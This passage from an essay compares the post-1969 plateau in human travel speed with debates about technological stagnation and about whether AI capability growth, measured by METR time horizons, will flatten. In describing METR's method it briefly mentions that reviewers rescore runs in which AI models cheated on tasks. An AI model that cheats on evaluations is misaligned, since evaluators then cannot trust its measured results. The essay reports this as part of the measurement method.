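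By 2006 Ayres no longer expected exponential economic growth to last until 2100. He argued that growth had depended on converting fuel into useful work ever more efficiently, and that most of those gains had come before 1970. He attributed the slowdown to engineers having used up the easiest improvements, institutions becoming rigid, and regulation protecting existing monopolies. The first explanation resembles Smil's, and the other two resemble Hall's. Ayres had given up extrapolation, but his warning that American growth could soon stop altogether still proved inaccurate. The economy shrank in 2008 and 2009 but has since grown far beyond its 2006 size.

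### Whether the plateau was foreseeable

Some people had seen limits to faster travel by 1970, although Feynman thought that nobody then had any idea progress in air transport was over. Goodmanson and Romberg had expected little benefit above Mach 3, and Platt had written in 1969 that travel speed was approaching its limits. *Advice and Dissent*, a history of scientists' role in American politics, shows that officials also understood the noise problem early. Government studies between 1960 and 1963 considered both sonic booms and engine noise, Congress held public hearings on them, and Kennedy's 1963 proposal for a supersonic airliner set design goals for both.

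The forecasters knew about the obstacles, but most of them still expected engineers to overcome them, which was reasonable given the previous thirty years. By 1969, anyone who looked beyond the speed chart could have seen two warnings. The budget and speed trends could not both continue, and the postwar growth rate would have taken travellers to the speed of light within about seventy years.

Better curve fitting would not have been enough. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) presented eight models and critically evaluated their performance. Having so many models is itself a problem, because curves that fit the same past speeds can have very different ceilings. *Forecasting airplane technologies* warns that commercial aircraft are especially hard to forecast because more outside factors affect them than affect military aircraft. But forecasters have done badly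 with military aircraft too, as shown by the regression that dated six of seven fighters several years too early.

A forecaster can instead ask how often trends of this kind stop. The AI Impacts survey contains 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average. If a trend is equally likely to end in any year, that average implies a chance of about 5 percent a year, or 40 percent within a decade. On that basis, a forecaster in 1969 should have taken the possibility of a plateau in the 1970s seriously, even without knowing its cause.

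Those figures are rough because AI Impacts judged the series by eye. In two of its 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerators, progress slowed but never quite stopped. At least three others were continuing when the data ended, so the true average is longer than the survey's 21 years. The eleven series also were not a random sample of technologies.

Even so, the human speed record has now stood for 57 years, while half of the plateaus in the survey lasted 17 years or less and the longest had reached 53. AI Impacts lists possible causes of plateaus, including physical limits, regulation, changes in research priorities, and basic designs that engineers have already perfected. A lack of customers for further improvement, which AI Impacts doesn't list, was probably the most important cause of the speed plateau.

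Understanding one plateau also offers limited help in predicting the next. In his 1997 message explaining why aircraft had stopped getting faster, Feynman also suggested that the rising cost of chip factories might hold Intel's Pentium processors at 500 megahertz for decades. Intel was selling a 1,000-megahertz Pentium by 2000.

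## The speed plateau in the debate over technological stagnation

Computers kept improving long after aircraft stopped getting faster. Some investors and economists think that since about 1970 progress has been rapid in computing and slow almost everywhere else in the economy. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a critique of this idea, describes it as a distinction between "bits" (software, data and networks) and "atoms" (energy, transport, manufacturing and medicine).

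### Thiel's argument from speed

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, made the best-known case for technological stagnation in "The End of the Future". *National Review* published the essay on 3 October 2011, according to Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?* Thiel admitted that scientific progress is very hard to judge. In an extract in *Peter Thiel* (2011), he asks who could compare nanotechnology, cryptography and superstring theory when each takes half a lifetime to master.

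Travel speed doesn't have this difficulty because anyone can check it. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* quotes Thiel calling travel speed "the most literal instance of non-acceleration". Thiel describes centuries of ever-faster sailing ships, railways, cars and aeroplanes, and says the trend reversed when Concorde retired in 2003.

"Reversed" is accurate only for the fastest scheduled service. In a later review of Ross Douthat's *The Decadent Society*, Thiel compared ordinary airliners, putting the Boeing 707 at 977 km/h and the 737 MAX at 839. This exaggerates the decline, because the 707 normally cruised at about 900 km/h, as today's long-haul airliners do, and the 737 MAX mostly flies shorter routes.

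Thiel did not rely on speed alone. The table converts some of the other figures that Wang collected into rates.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Grain yields | 2.8% a year, 1950–1980 | 1.3% a year, 1980–2011 |
| Life expectancy of American men | 4.7 years gained, 1970–1990 | 3.8 years gained, 1990–2010 |
| Average American income, after inflation | 3.8% a year, 1932–1972 | 0.5% a year, 1972–2012 |

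Percentage growth in grain yields slowed after 1980 partly because yields started from a higher base. If the 1950 yield is set to 100, yields rose by 126 points up to 1980 and by another 106 up to 2011, so farmers added almost as much grain per acre in the later period. The income comparison starts near the bottom of the Great Depression, which makes growth in the earlier period look stronger. Output per person roughly doubled between 1972 and 2012, so the 22 percent gain that Thiel gives for those years must refer to something narrower, such as a typical worker's pay.

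### Cowen, Gordon and Kay

Thiel thinks something "broke" around 1970 and largely blames restrictions. He has said that rocket scientists went to Wall Street partly because they were "not allowed to build rockets and supersonic planes". Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave a less political explanation in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown by picking "low-hanging fruit" such as free land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, and the schooling of talented people who had previously received little, and that growth slowed once the country had used these up. He expected new breakthroughs eventually.

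Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was more pessimistic. *Has America grown old, and can no longer grow?* reproduces the abstract of his 2012 paper, in which he argues that the past 250 years of growth may be a unique episode. He credits the inventions of 1870–1900, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, with most of the rapid productivity growth between 1890 and 1972. Computers and the internet produced only a short revival between 1996 and 2004.

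Gordon lists transport speed among the improvements that "could happen only once", along with urbanisation and central heating. Jets cut an Atlantic crossing from about five days to six or seven hours, so no later invention can save as much time.

Thiel and Gordon disagree about what the plateau means. If restrictions caused it, removing them should make travel faster again. If jets had already delivered most of the benefit, removing restrictions would change little.

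John Kay, a British economist, had reached a similar view of progress by about 1999, after finding a 1967 list by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. Kahn and Wiener used historical trends to list innovations that would "almost certainly" arrive by 2000. They did well in electronics, where they expected fax machines, real-time banking and perhaps pocket phones, although they missed miniaturisation and the personal computer. In transport they expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and interplanetary travel. They also expected new kinds of power station, human hibernation and cities lit by artificial moons.

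Kay concluded that anyone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected too much in every field except electronics. Kahn and Wiener's list is broader evidence than travel speed alone, because they wrote it before anyone knew which fields would stall. But programmed dreams and artificial moons did not continue any measured trend, so their absence is not evidence that a trend slowed. Some other items on the list, such as battery-powered cars and effective weight-loss drugs, arrived late but are now common.

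### The productivity figures

Economists try to settle the question with productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more machines or more schooling, so economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital. Its growth rate is approximately

TFP growth = g(Y) − α · g(K) − (1 − α) · g(L)

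where g(Y), g(K) and g(L) are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is capital's share of total costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 output grew by 2.6 percent, capital by 2.7 percent and labour, adjusted for skills, by 1.1 percent. With α at about 0.38, capital and labour together account for 1.7 points of growth. The remainder, 0.8 points after rounding, is TFP growth. It includes economies of scale and shifts of resources between industries as well as new technology.

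The table gives average yearly growth in American business outside farming. The rates before 1990 are rounded from commonly cited estimates, and the rest come from the bureau.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | about 2.8% | about 2% |
| 1973–1990 | about 1.4% | about 0.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

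Output per hour doubles in 25 years if it grows 2.8 percent a year, but takes 50 years at 1.4 percent. Equitable Growth (2014) describes the fall in total factor productivity growth after 1973 as a collapse, and hardly anyone disputes that growth slowed then.

Growth recovered in the mid-1990s and fell again about ten years later. The row for 2000–2007 does not show this fall because it covers years on both sides of it. According to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), labour productivity growth dropped from 3.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2004–2015, and slower TFP growth accounted for 60 to 65 percent of the drop.

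This later slowdown does not fit well with the contrast between bits and atoms. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, located it in industries that make information technology or use it intensively. He thought they were returning to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains. Thiel himself had pointed out that employment in the computer industry doubled in the 1990s but grew by only 17 percent in the following decade or so.

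### What speed leaves out

Speed is a poor index of progress even within aviation. *Stalling Progress in Aviation*, a blog post that endorses Thiel's argument, reproduces Vaclav Smil's map of how far an airliner could fly in six hours. That distance grew enormously between 1940 and 1960 and hardly at all afterwards. But the distance a passenger could fly for a fixed sum of money kept growing. American fares fell enough between 1980 and 2006 that the same money bought about 1.7 times as much flying. Airliners also became far safer and burned much less fuel.

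Thiel's side can reasonably answer that the cost of flying also used to fall faster. According to figures from Rosenberg and colleagues, the cost per seat-mile fell by about 8 percent a year between the Fokker airliner of 1928 and the DC-8 jet. The later drop in fares was about 2 percent a year. Fares and aircraft costs are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that progress in aviation slowed.

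Measuring only speed also misses inventions that make journeys unnecessary. Working from home saves a commuter more time than any faster train could. The Hudson Institute argues that the technology for remote work quietly transformed offices and cities while prominent observers were lamenting the end of progress.

Some economists reply that official productivity figures miss gains like these. Lower risk of death in a plane crash, for example, barely affects measured output per hour. Kay accepts that statisticians underestimate improvements in quality, but they always have. Mismeasurement could explain away the slowdown only if they were missing much more than they used to. Raising growth in 1973–1990 from 1.4 to 2.8 percent a year would mean that by 1990 true output was more than a quarter higher than recorded. Free online services can't explain that gap, since the web did not yet exist.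 They could more plausibly explain part of the slowdown after 2004.

Another reply is that money and talented people moved to computing because it offered better returns. Thiel describes the same move but thinks regulation pushed engineers out of other fields. Both accounts explain why aircraft stalled while chips improved, but the move to computing doesn't explain why total growth slowed. If people had simply moved to more productive work, productivity growth across the whole economy should have held up, and it fell.

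### From one plateau to a general slowdown

The productivity slowdown is hard to explain by the plateau in speed, because airliner speeds levelled off in 1958 and output per hour kept growing quickly for another fifteen years. Air transport also accounts for less than 1 percent of American output, so doubling its productivity every decade would have directly added less than 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth, although faster travel might also have helped other industries.

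Plateaus are common too. In the AI Impacts survey, they lasted about as long as periods of progress, so at any given moment about half of such series would be flat. Suppose three quarters would be flat during a general slowdown. Someone who gives a slowdown a 50 percent probability should raise it only to 60 percent after learning that one randomly chosen series is flat. Finding that eight out of ten series are flat would raise it from 50 to about 86 percent, if the series were independent.

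Thiel picked speed after it had stalled, and a critic could just as easily pick the cost of computing or the safety of flying to argue the opposite. Speed is also a poor guide to other technologies, because it plateaued largely because going faster was so expensive and saved less and less time. Neither is a reason to expect slower progress in medicine or farming. A cause that affected many industries at once, such as hostility to new technology or a shortage of good ideas, would justify a broader conclusion.

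Impressions of stagnation are also unreliable. *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* quotes the management writer Peter Drucker, who complained in 1967 that economic development had "apparently gone sterile" since 1913. American productivity was then growing at close to its fastest rate ever, and Kahn and Wiener published their optimistic list the same year.

Better evidence for a general slowdown would come from many measures, chosen in advance and weighted by how much people spend on each. The case would be strong if most of them slowed at about the same time, in several countries and under different regulations. The fall in TFP growth after 1973 partly meets this standard, because TFP covers most of the economy and its growth slowed in other rich countries too. This is far better evidence for the stagnation thesis than the speed of airliners, but it cannot show what caused the slowdown.

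### The debate in 2026

AI has so far changed the main participants' minds less than one might expect. In a June 2025 interview with Douthat, Thiel compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s and was not sure that AI would end the stagnation. Cowen estimated in early 2025 that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, because much of the economy would be slow to use it.

Gordon has a public bet with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects AI to raise productivity. Gordon wins if American output per hour grows by no more than 1.8 percent a year between early 2020 and the end of 2029. He is currently behind, since growth averaged 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). For Gordon to win, growth would have to drop to about 1 percent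 a year for the rest of the decade.

A rate of 2.1 percent equals the average since 1947, but that average includes the slow decades, and the rate is well below the pace before 1973. The revival of the 1990s was stronger, yet it lasted less than ten years.

In the latest quarterly figure, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, so the change over a full year is a better guide. The full-year change was 2.9 percent in the first quarter, based on the figures in The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026), and 2.1 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

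TFP shows even less sign of a boom. It grew by 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Poleg's *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* tracks a version that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, and finds no sustained acceleration up to June 2026.

*Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that British output per hour rose by 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter. It was only 8.8 percent above its 2019 level, or little more than 1 percent growth a year. Even that figure depends on a new way of counting hours worked, which gives faster growth than the old survey did.

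A productivity boom confined to software would fit Thiel's thesis, since he never denied that computing was advancing. Manufacturing is a better test of progress in physical technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that American manufacturing productivity grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 0.5 percent a year from 2019 to mid-2026. Its average growth since 1987 is 2.1 percent a year, which implies nearly 4 percent a year between 1987 and 2007. Factories making computers and chips produced much of that earlier gain. Even so, manufacturing's weakest years began more than three decades after the date Thiel gives for the end of rapid progress.

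## What the speed curve says about extrapolating AI capability

Productivity figures show at most a modest effect from AI so far, but tests of AI models show their capabilities growing very fast. The best-known chart of that growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. People cite the speed record when they argue about how long this growth can last.

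### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure in more detail.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.
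2. Paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task.
3. Each AI model attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve in the last step is

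p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. METR also reports a horizon for 80 percent success, which is shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

METR then plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, which means that h grows exponentially. According to a review on emptysqua.re, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes in February 2025. That is 10.6 doublings in six years, or one about every seven months.

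A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

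### The latest estimates and the shortage of hard tasks

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | later in 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold every year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original seven-month doubling time.

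Measurement has become much harder as the models have improved. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, leaving few it could not solve (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95 percent confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

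The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks, because METR often has to estimate them instead of timing people. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the growth in time horizons. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon matched her original 80th percentile and was well below her revised guess, although the two task suites are not strictly comparable.

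### Cegłowski's Boeing engineer

In *Web Design* (2014), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski uses the speed plateau to warn the computer industry. He imagines offering a Boeing engineer in 1965 a look at air travel fifty years later. The engineer was born around the time of the first powered flights and has seen airliners go from 170 km/h to nearly 1,000, so he would expect Moon bases and routine supersonic travel between any two cities. Instead he would see the Boeing 787, which looks much like a 707.

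Cegłowski blamed the plateau in travel speed on rising costs, side effects such as the sonic boom, and above all existing aircraft being "good enough". He thought computing had reached the same point. Intel had abandoned plans for a 7 GHz processor because of its heat and had started putting several slower processors on each chip. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would be recognisably the same as that of 2014.

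He was talking about the web and personal computers, and made no forecast about AI. He was right about processors, whose clock speeds have risen only modestly since then. But running many calculations in parallel suits neural networks very well, so the change he described as the end of a trend helped start another one, which a forecaster tracking only clock speed would have missed.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

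Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They took the 15 models that had set records and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, on 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. The fit's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

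That comparison favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which are roughly percentage errors. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute miss counts the same whether a model's horizon is two seconds or two hours. A curve fitted this way depends almost entirely on the last few models.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the fitted curve must level off at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours. METR published that result on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the newest model in the paper's data was from November. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its very wide confidence interval was above the ceiling.

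The paper also contains a more interesting model, which treats capability as a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The first, b, is the quality of the underlying language model. The second, r, is the gain from training models to reason step by step before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. It is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own logistic curve. In the best fit, b passed its inflection point in November 2024 and r was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when the seven-month trend gives a horizon of roughly seven hours, and then flattens. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is several times longer than that.

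This is an envelope curve with a fixed number of successors. In a simplified version with k technologies whose growth curves are equally steep, Ge and colleagues prove that growth continues until the last technology passes its inflection point. Their formula implies that the growth rate falls by about 1/k of its initial value each time a technology saturates. The forecast therefore depends on k, and they say that only someone who knows the field can judge whether another breakthrough is coming.

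Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and asked others to check both curves against new data. New data soon showed that their curves were too low. METR's original seven-month trend was also too low, but by a smaller margin.

METR had considered a logistic curve and rejected it. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's own estimate put the inflection point far in the future. METR calls the curve a poor fit because it has seen no slowing, and small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. Lenz's curve for combat aircraft had the same weakness. Its ceiling was eight times too high, while the ceiling in the simple fit of 2026 was already too low when the fit was published.

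### Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens and gives the airspeed record as an example, but he objects to assuming that the bend comes just when someone happens to be analysing the data. He compares the Wharton paper with repeated official forecasts that growth in solar installations would level off, and with UN projections that birth rates would stop falling.

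In all three examples, people declared a plateau too early, so the examples cannot show how often that happens. Clauser's 1967 rule that speed forecasts prove too cautious had the same flaw.

Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. He writes that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and a smart economist could have worked out that no country would pay for the next technology. The economist's part of the forecast mattered more. The engineer would have had more trouble than Alexander suggests, since the SR-71's limit came from its turbojets, and ramjets can work up to about Mach 5, which is about 50% faster than the record.

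For someone who knows nothing about the cause, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that one should expect a process to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The calculation assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's total life. If the trend has lasted T years and will last L in all, the fraction T/L is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if T/L is greater than T/(T + s), so

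chance of ending within s years = s / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent, and the chance that it ends within seven is one half. (He describes seven more years as the average, but it is the median. The average of this distribution is infinite.)

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander also writes that the relevant T is the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's curve became steeper after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Counting from then, T is about 20 months in May 2026, which gives a 55 percent chance that the trend will change again within two years. But that change could be a further acceleration.

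### The same rule in 1969

In 1969, when powered flight was 66 years old, the rule gave a 13 percent chance (10/76) that the rise in speed would end within ten years. The rise ended that May. Other starting dates would have given very different probabilities.

| Trend dated from | Years by 1969 | Chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1830, early railways | 139 | 7% |
| 1903, first powered flight | 66 | 13% |
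| 1947, first supersonic flight | 22 | 31% |
| 1961, first crewed orbit | 8 | 56% |

One miss at 13 percent is weak evidence against the rule, since events with that probability should happen about one time in eight. The test is also biased against the rule, because we picked 1969 knowing that the trend stopped there. A forecaster who applied the rule every year from 1904 to 1969 would have given an average probability of 30 percent to the trend ending within the next decade, but the trend ended within a decade in only about one in six of those cases. On average, the rule overestimated the chance of an end, mostly when aviation was young.

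The miss counts slightly in favour of a rule that gave a higher probability of a plateau. The AI Impacts survey of plateaus implied that a trend has about a 5 percent chance of ending each year, or 40 percent over a decade, whatever its age. Someone who thought the two rules equally good beforehand would now favour the survey's rate by three to one, before allowing for the fact that people discuss speed because it stopped. But applying 5 percent a year to AI gives only a 10 percent chance of an end within two years, less than half of Alexander's figure, so the rule that would have done better in 1969 is also the more optimistic one about AI's near future.

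Both rules are meant for people who have no other information. By Lindy's law, a speed record that has stood for 57 years has a 15 percent chance of being broken in the next ten. Anyone who knows that Artemis II missed the record by about 100 mph, and that NASA plans to send more crews to the Moon, should put the chance much higher.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) avoids one weakness of the Wharton paper by testing curves on data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted each curve to models released before a cutoff date, used it to predict later ones, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

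The group compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of capability. One was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon itself grows exponentially. The others were an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

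Three of the four measures had accelerated. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit best, with a jump at the start and a slope two to three times as steep as before. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

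Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The test was also unlikely to find a plateau, because none of the eight curves levels off.

Acceleration is weak evidence that a plateau is far away. In the mid-1960s, the same test would very probably have shown the speed record accelerating too, a few years before it stopped rising.

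### Miles per hour and hours of work

Speed forecasters could measure progress in equal units, since an extra 100 mph is the same increase at any speed, but AI capability has no agreed unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about exponential growth or hitting a wall need a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that no existing measure of AI has one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. There is no way to tell whether the 16-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was a smaller improvement than the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

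Hours of human work have a similar problem, although they seem a more natural unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of the curve's rise required relatively little improvement in AI.

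The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those timings as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had hired more skilled people for harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

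Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but that most months-long projects consist of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might be able to handle projects of any size. Horizons beyond 80 hours would then matter less, much as a spacecraft at orbital speed needs no more speed to stay up. She doubts that such teams would fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task.

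The speed forecasts failed even though speed has good units, because they left out the shrinking value of each extra 100 mph. A better scale for AI capability would likewise not show how much each step is worth.

### Successors and feedback

Reasoning models are to AI roughly what jets were to aircraft, a new method that took over as the old one became harder to improve. The switch has been smoother than the one from airliners to spacecraft, because GPT-4 users could use a reasoning model for the same work the day it came out. Revenue from existing customers can therefore help pay for the next method, although it may not grow as fast as developers' spending on computing.

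AI also has a feedback loop that aviation lacked, because AI models now do some of the work of improving AI. A METR report of 5 November 2026, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's guess that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which they take to mean a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

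Feedback does not guarantee that growth continues. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of the pace shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments isn't yet holding research back severely. But he considers it plausible that the shortage will do so later, and that some improvements appear only when developers train larger models. AI forecasters have a reason to expect some successor technologies, whereas the 1960s forecasters assumed they would keep arriving, but AI forecasters can't yet say how many to expect.

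### Record models and everyday work

METR's trend line uses only models that set a record when they were released, so, like the speed record, it can't fall. Counting only record-setters matters less for AI than it did for aircraft. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including one that counted all the main numbered releases from three companies whether or not they set records, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. Most record-setting models are also sold to the public, which Apollo flights never were.

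The larger gap is between test tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam put the projected horizon at 26.7 hours and OpenAI's central estimate at about 12 minutes, a ratio of 133. By comparison, the human speed record in 1970 was 44 times the speed of a typical airliner.

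Naam's ratios are less certain than they look because he had to convert ECI scores into time horizons. He also acknowledges objections that the index may be a poor choice and that some of the tasks may be impossible. But other results from November 2026 point the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

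Capability may still be growing despite these gaps, but extending METR's curve forecasts only performance on well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Forecasting what happens in offices and laboratories requires a separate argument. The speed forecasters made no comparable argument when they extrapolated from the X-15 to hypersonic airliners.

### How much the analogy can support

Speed is a good counterexample to the claim that a capability will keep growing because its curve has been steep and regular. Lenz's curve matched the official records almost exactly for twenty years, and the human speed record was still accelerating shortly before it stopped rising.

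The analogy is a much weaker reason to expect AI to flatten soon. By 1962, it was possible to measure both the steeply rising cost of going faster and the shrinking benefit. A sceptic about AI needs similar evidence about AI itself, which the shape of the airspeed curve can't provide. AI also differs from air travel in that newer systems have reached the same customers as earlier ones, and current systems help to build the next. I would therefore put little weight on the speed record when estimating the date of an AI plateau, but a good deal on it when someone offers a fitted curve as the whole argument.

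If AI does follow a logistic curve, growth could slow quickly. With an early doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would go from a quarter of its ceiling to half in less than six months, while the doubling time lengthened from 4.8 to 7.2 months. METR might measure only a handful of record-setting models in that time, and the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was twelve times the bottom.

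## Whether economics could cap AI capability as it capped speed

Fuel bills, fares and the value of travellers' time explained the speed plateau better than any fitted curve, and similar evidence now exists for AI. The hypothesis is that frontier AI stops advancing because the next improvement costs more than customers, investors or governments will pay, even though engineers know how to make it. If the limit were technical, spending more would not produce the improvement.

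A company has reason to build a better model if

T · (ΔR − ΔC) > F

where F is the cost of developing it, ΔR the extra revenue it brings in each year, ΔC the extra yearly cost of running it, and T the number of years before a newer model replaces it. A model that costs $10 billion to develop and leads the market for six months has to earn an extra $20 billion a year after running costs. Concorde failed this test because few airlines bought it and it was expensive to fly. AI would stall in the same way if development and running costs outgrew revenue for long enough.

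### The rising cost of the frontier

Computing is the largest expense. The first rate in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), the last from *Slowdown After 2028*, and the others from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | about 4-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
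| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold |
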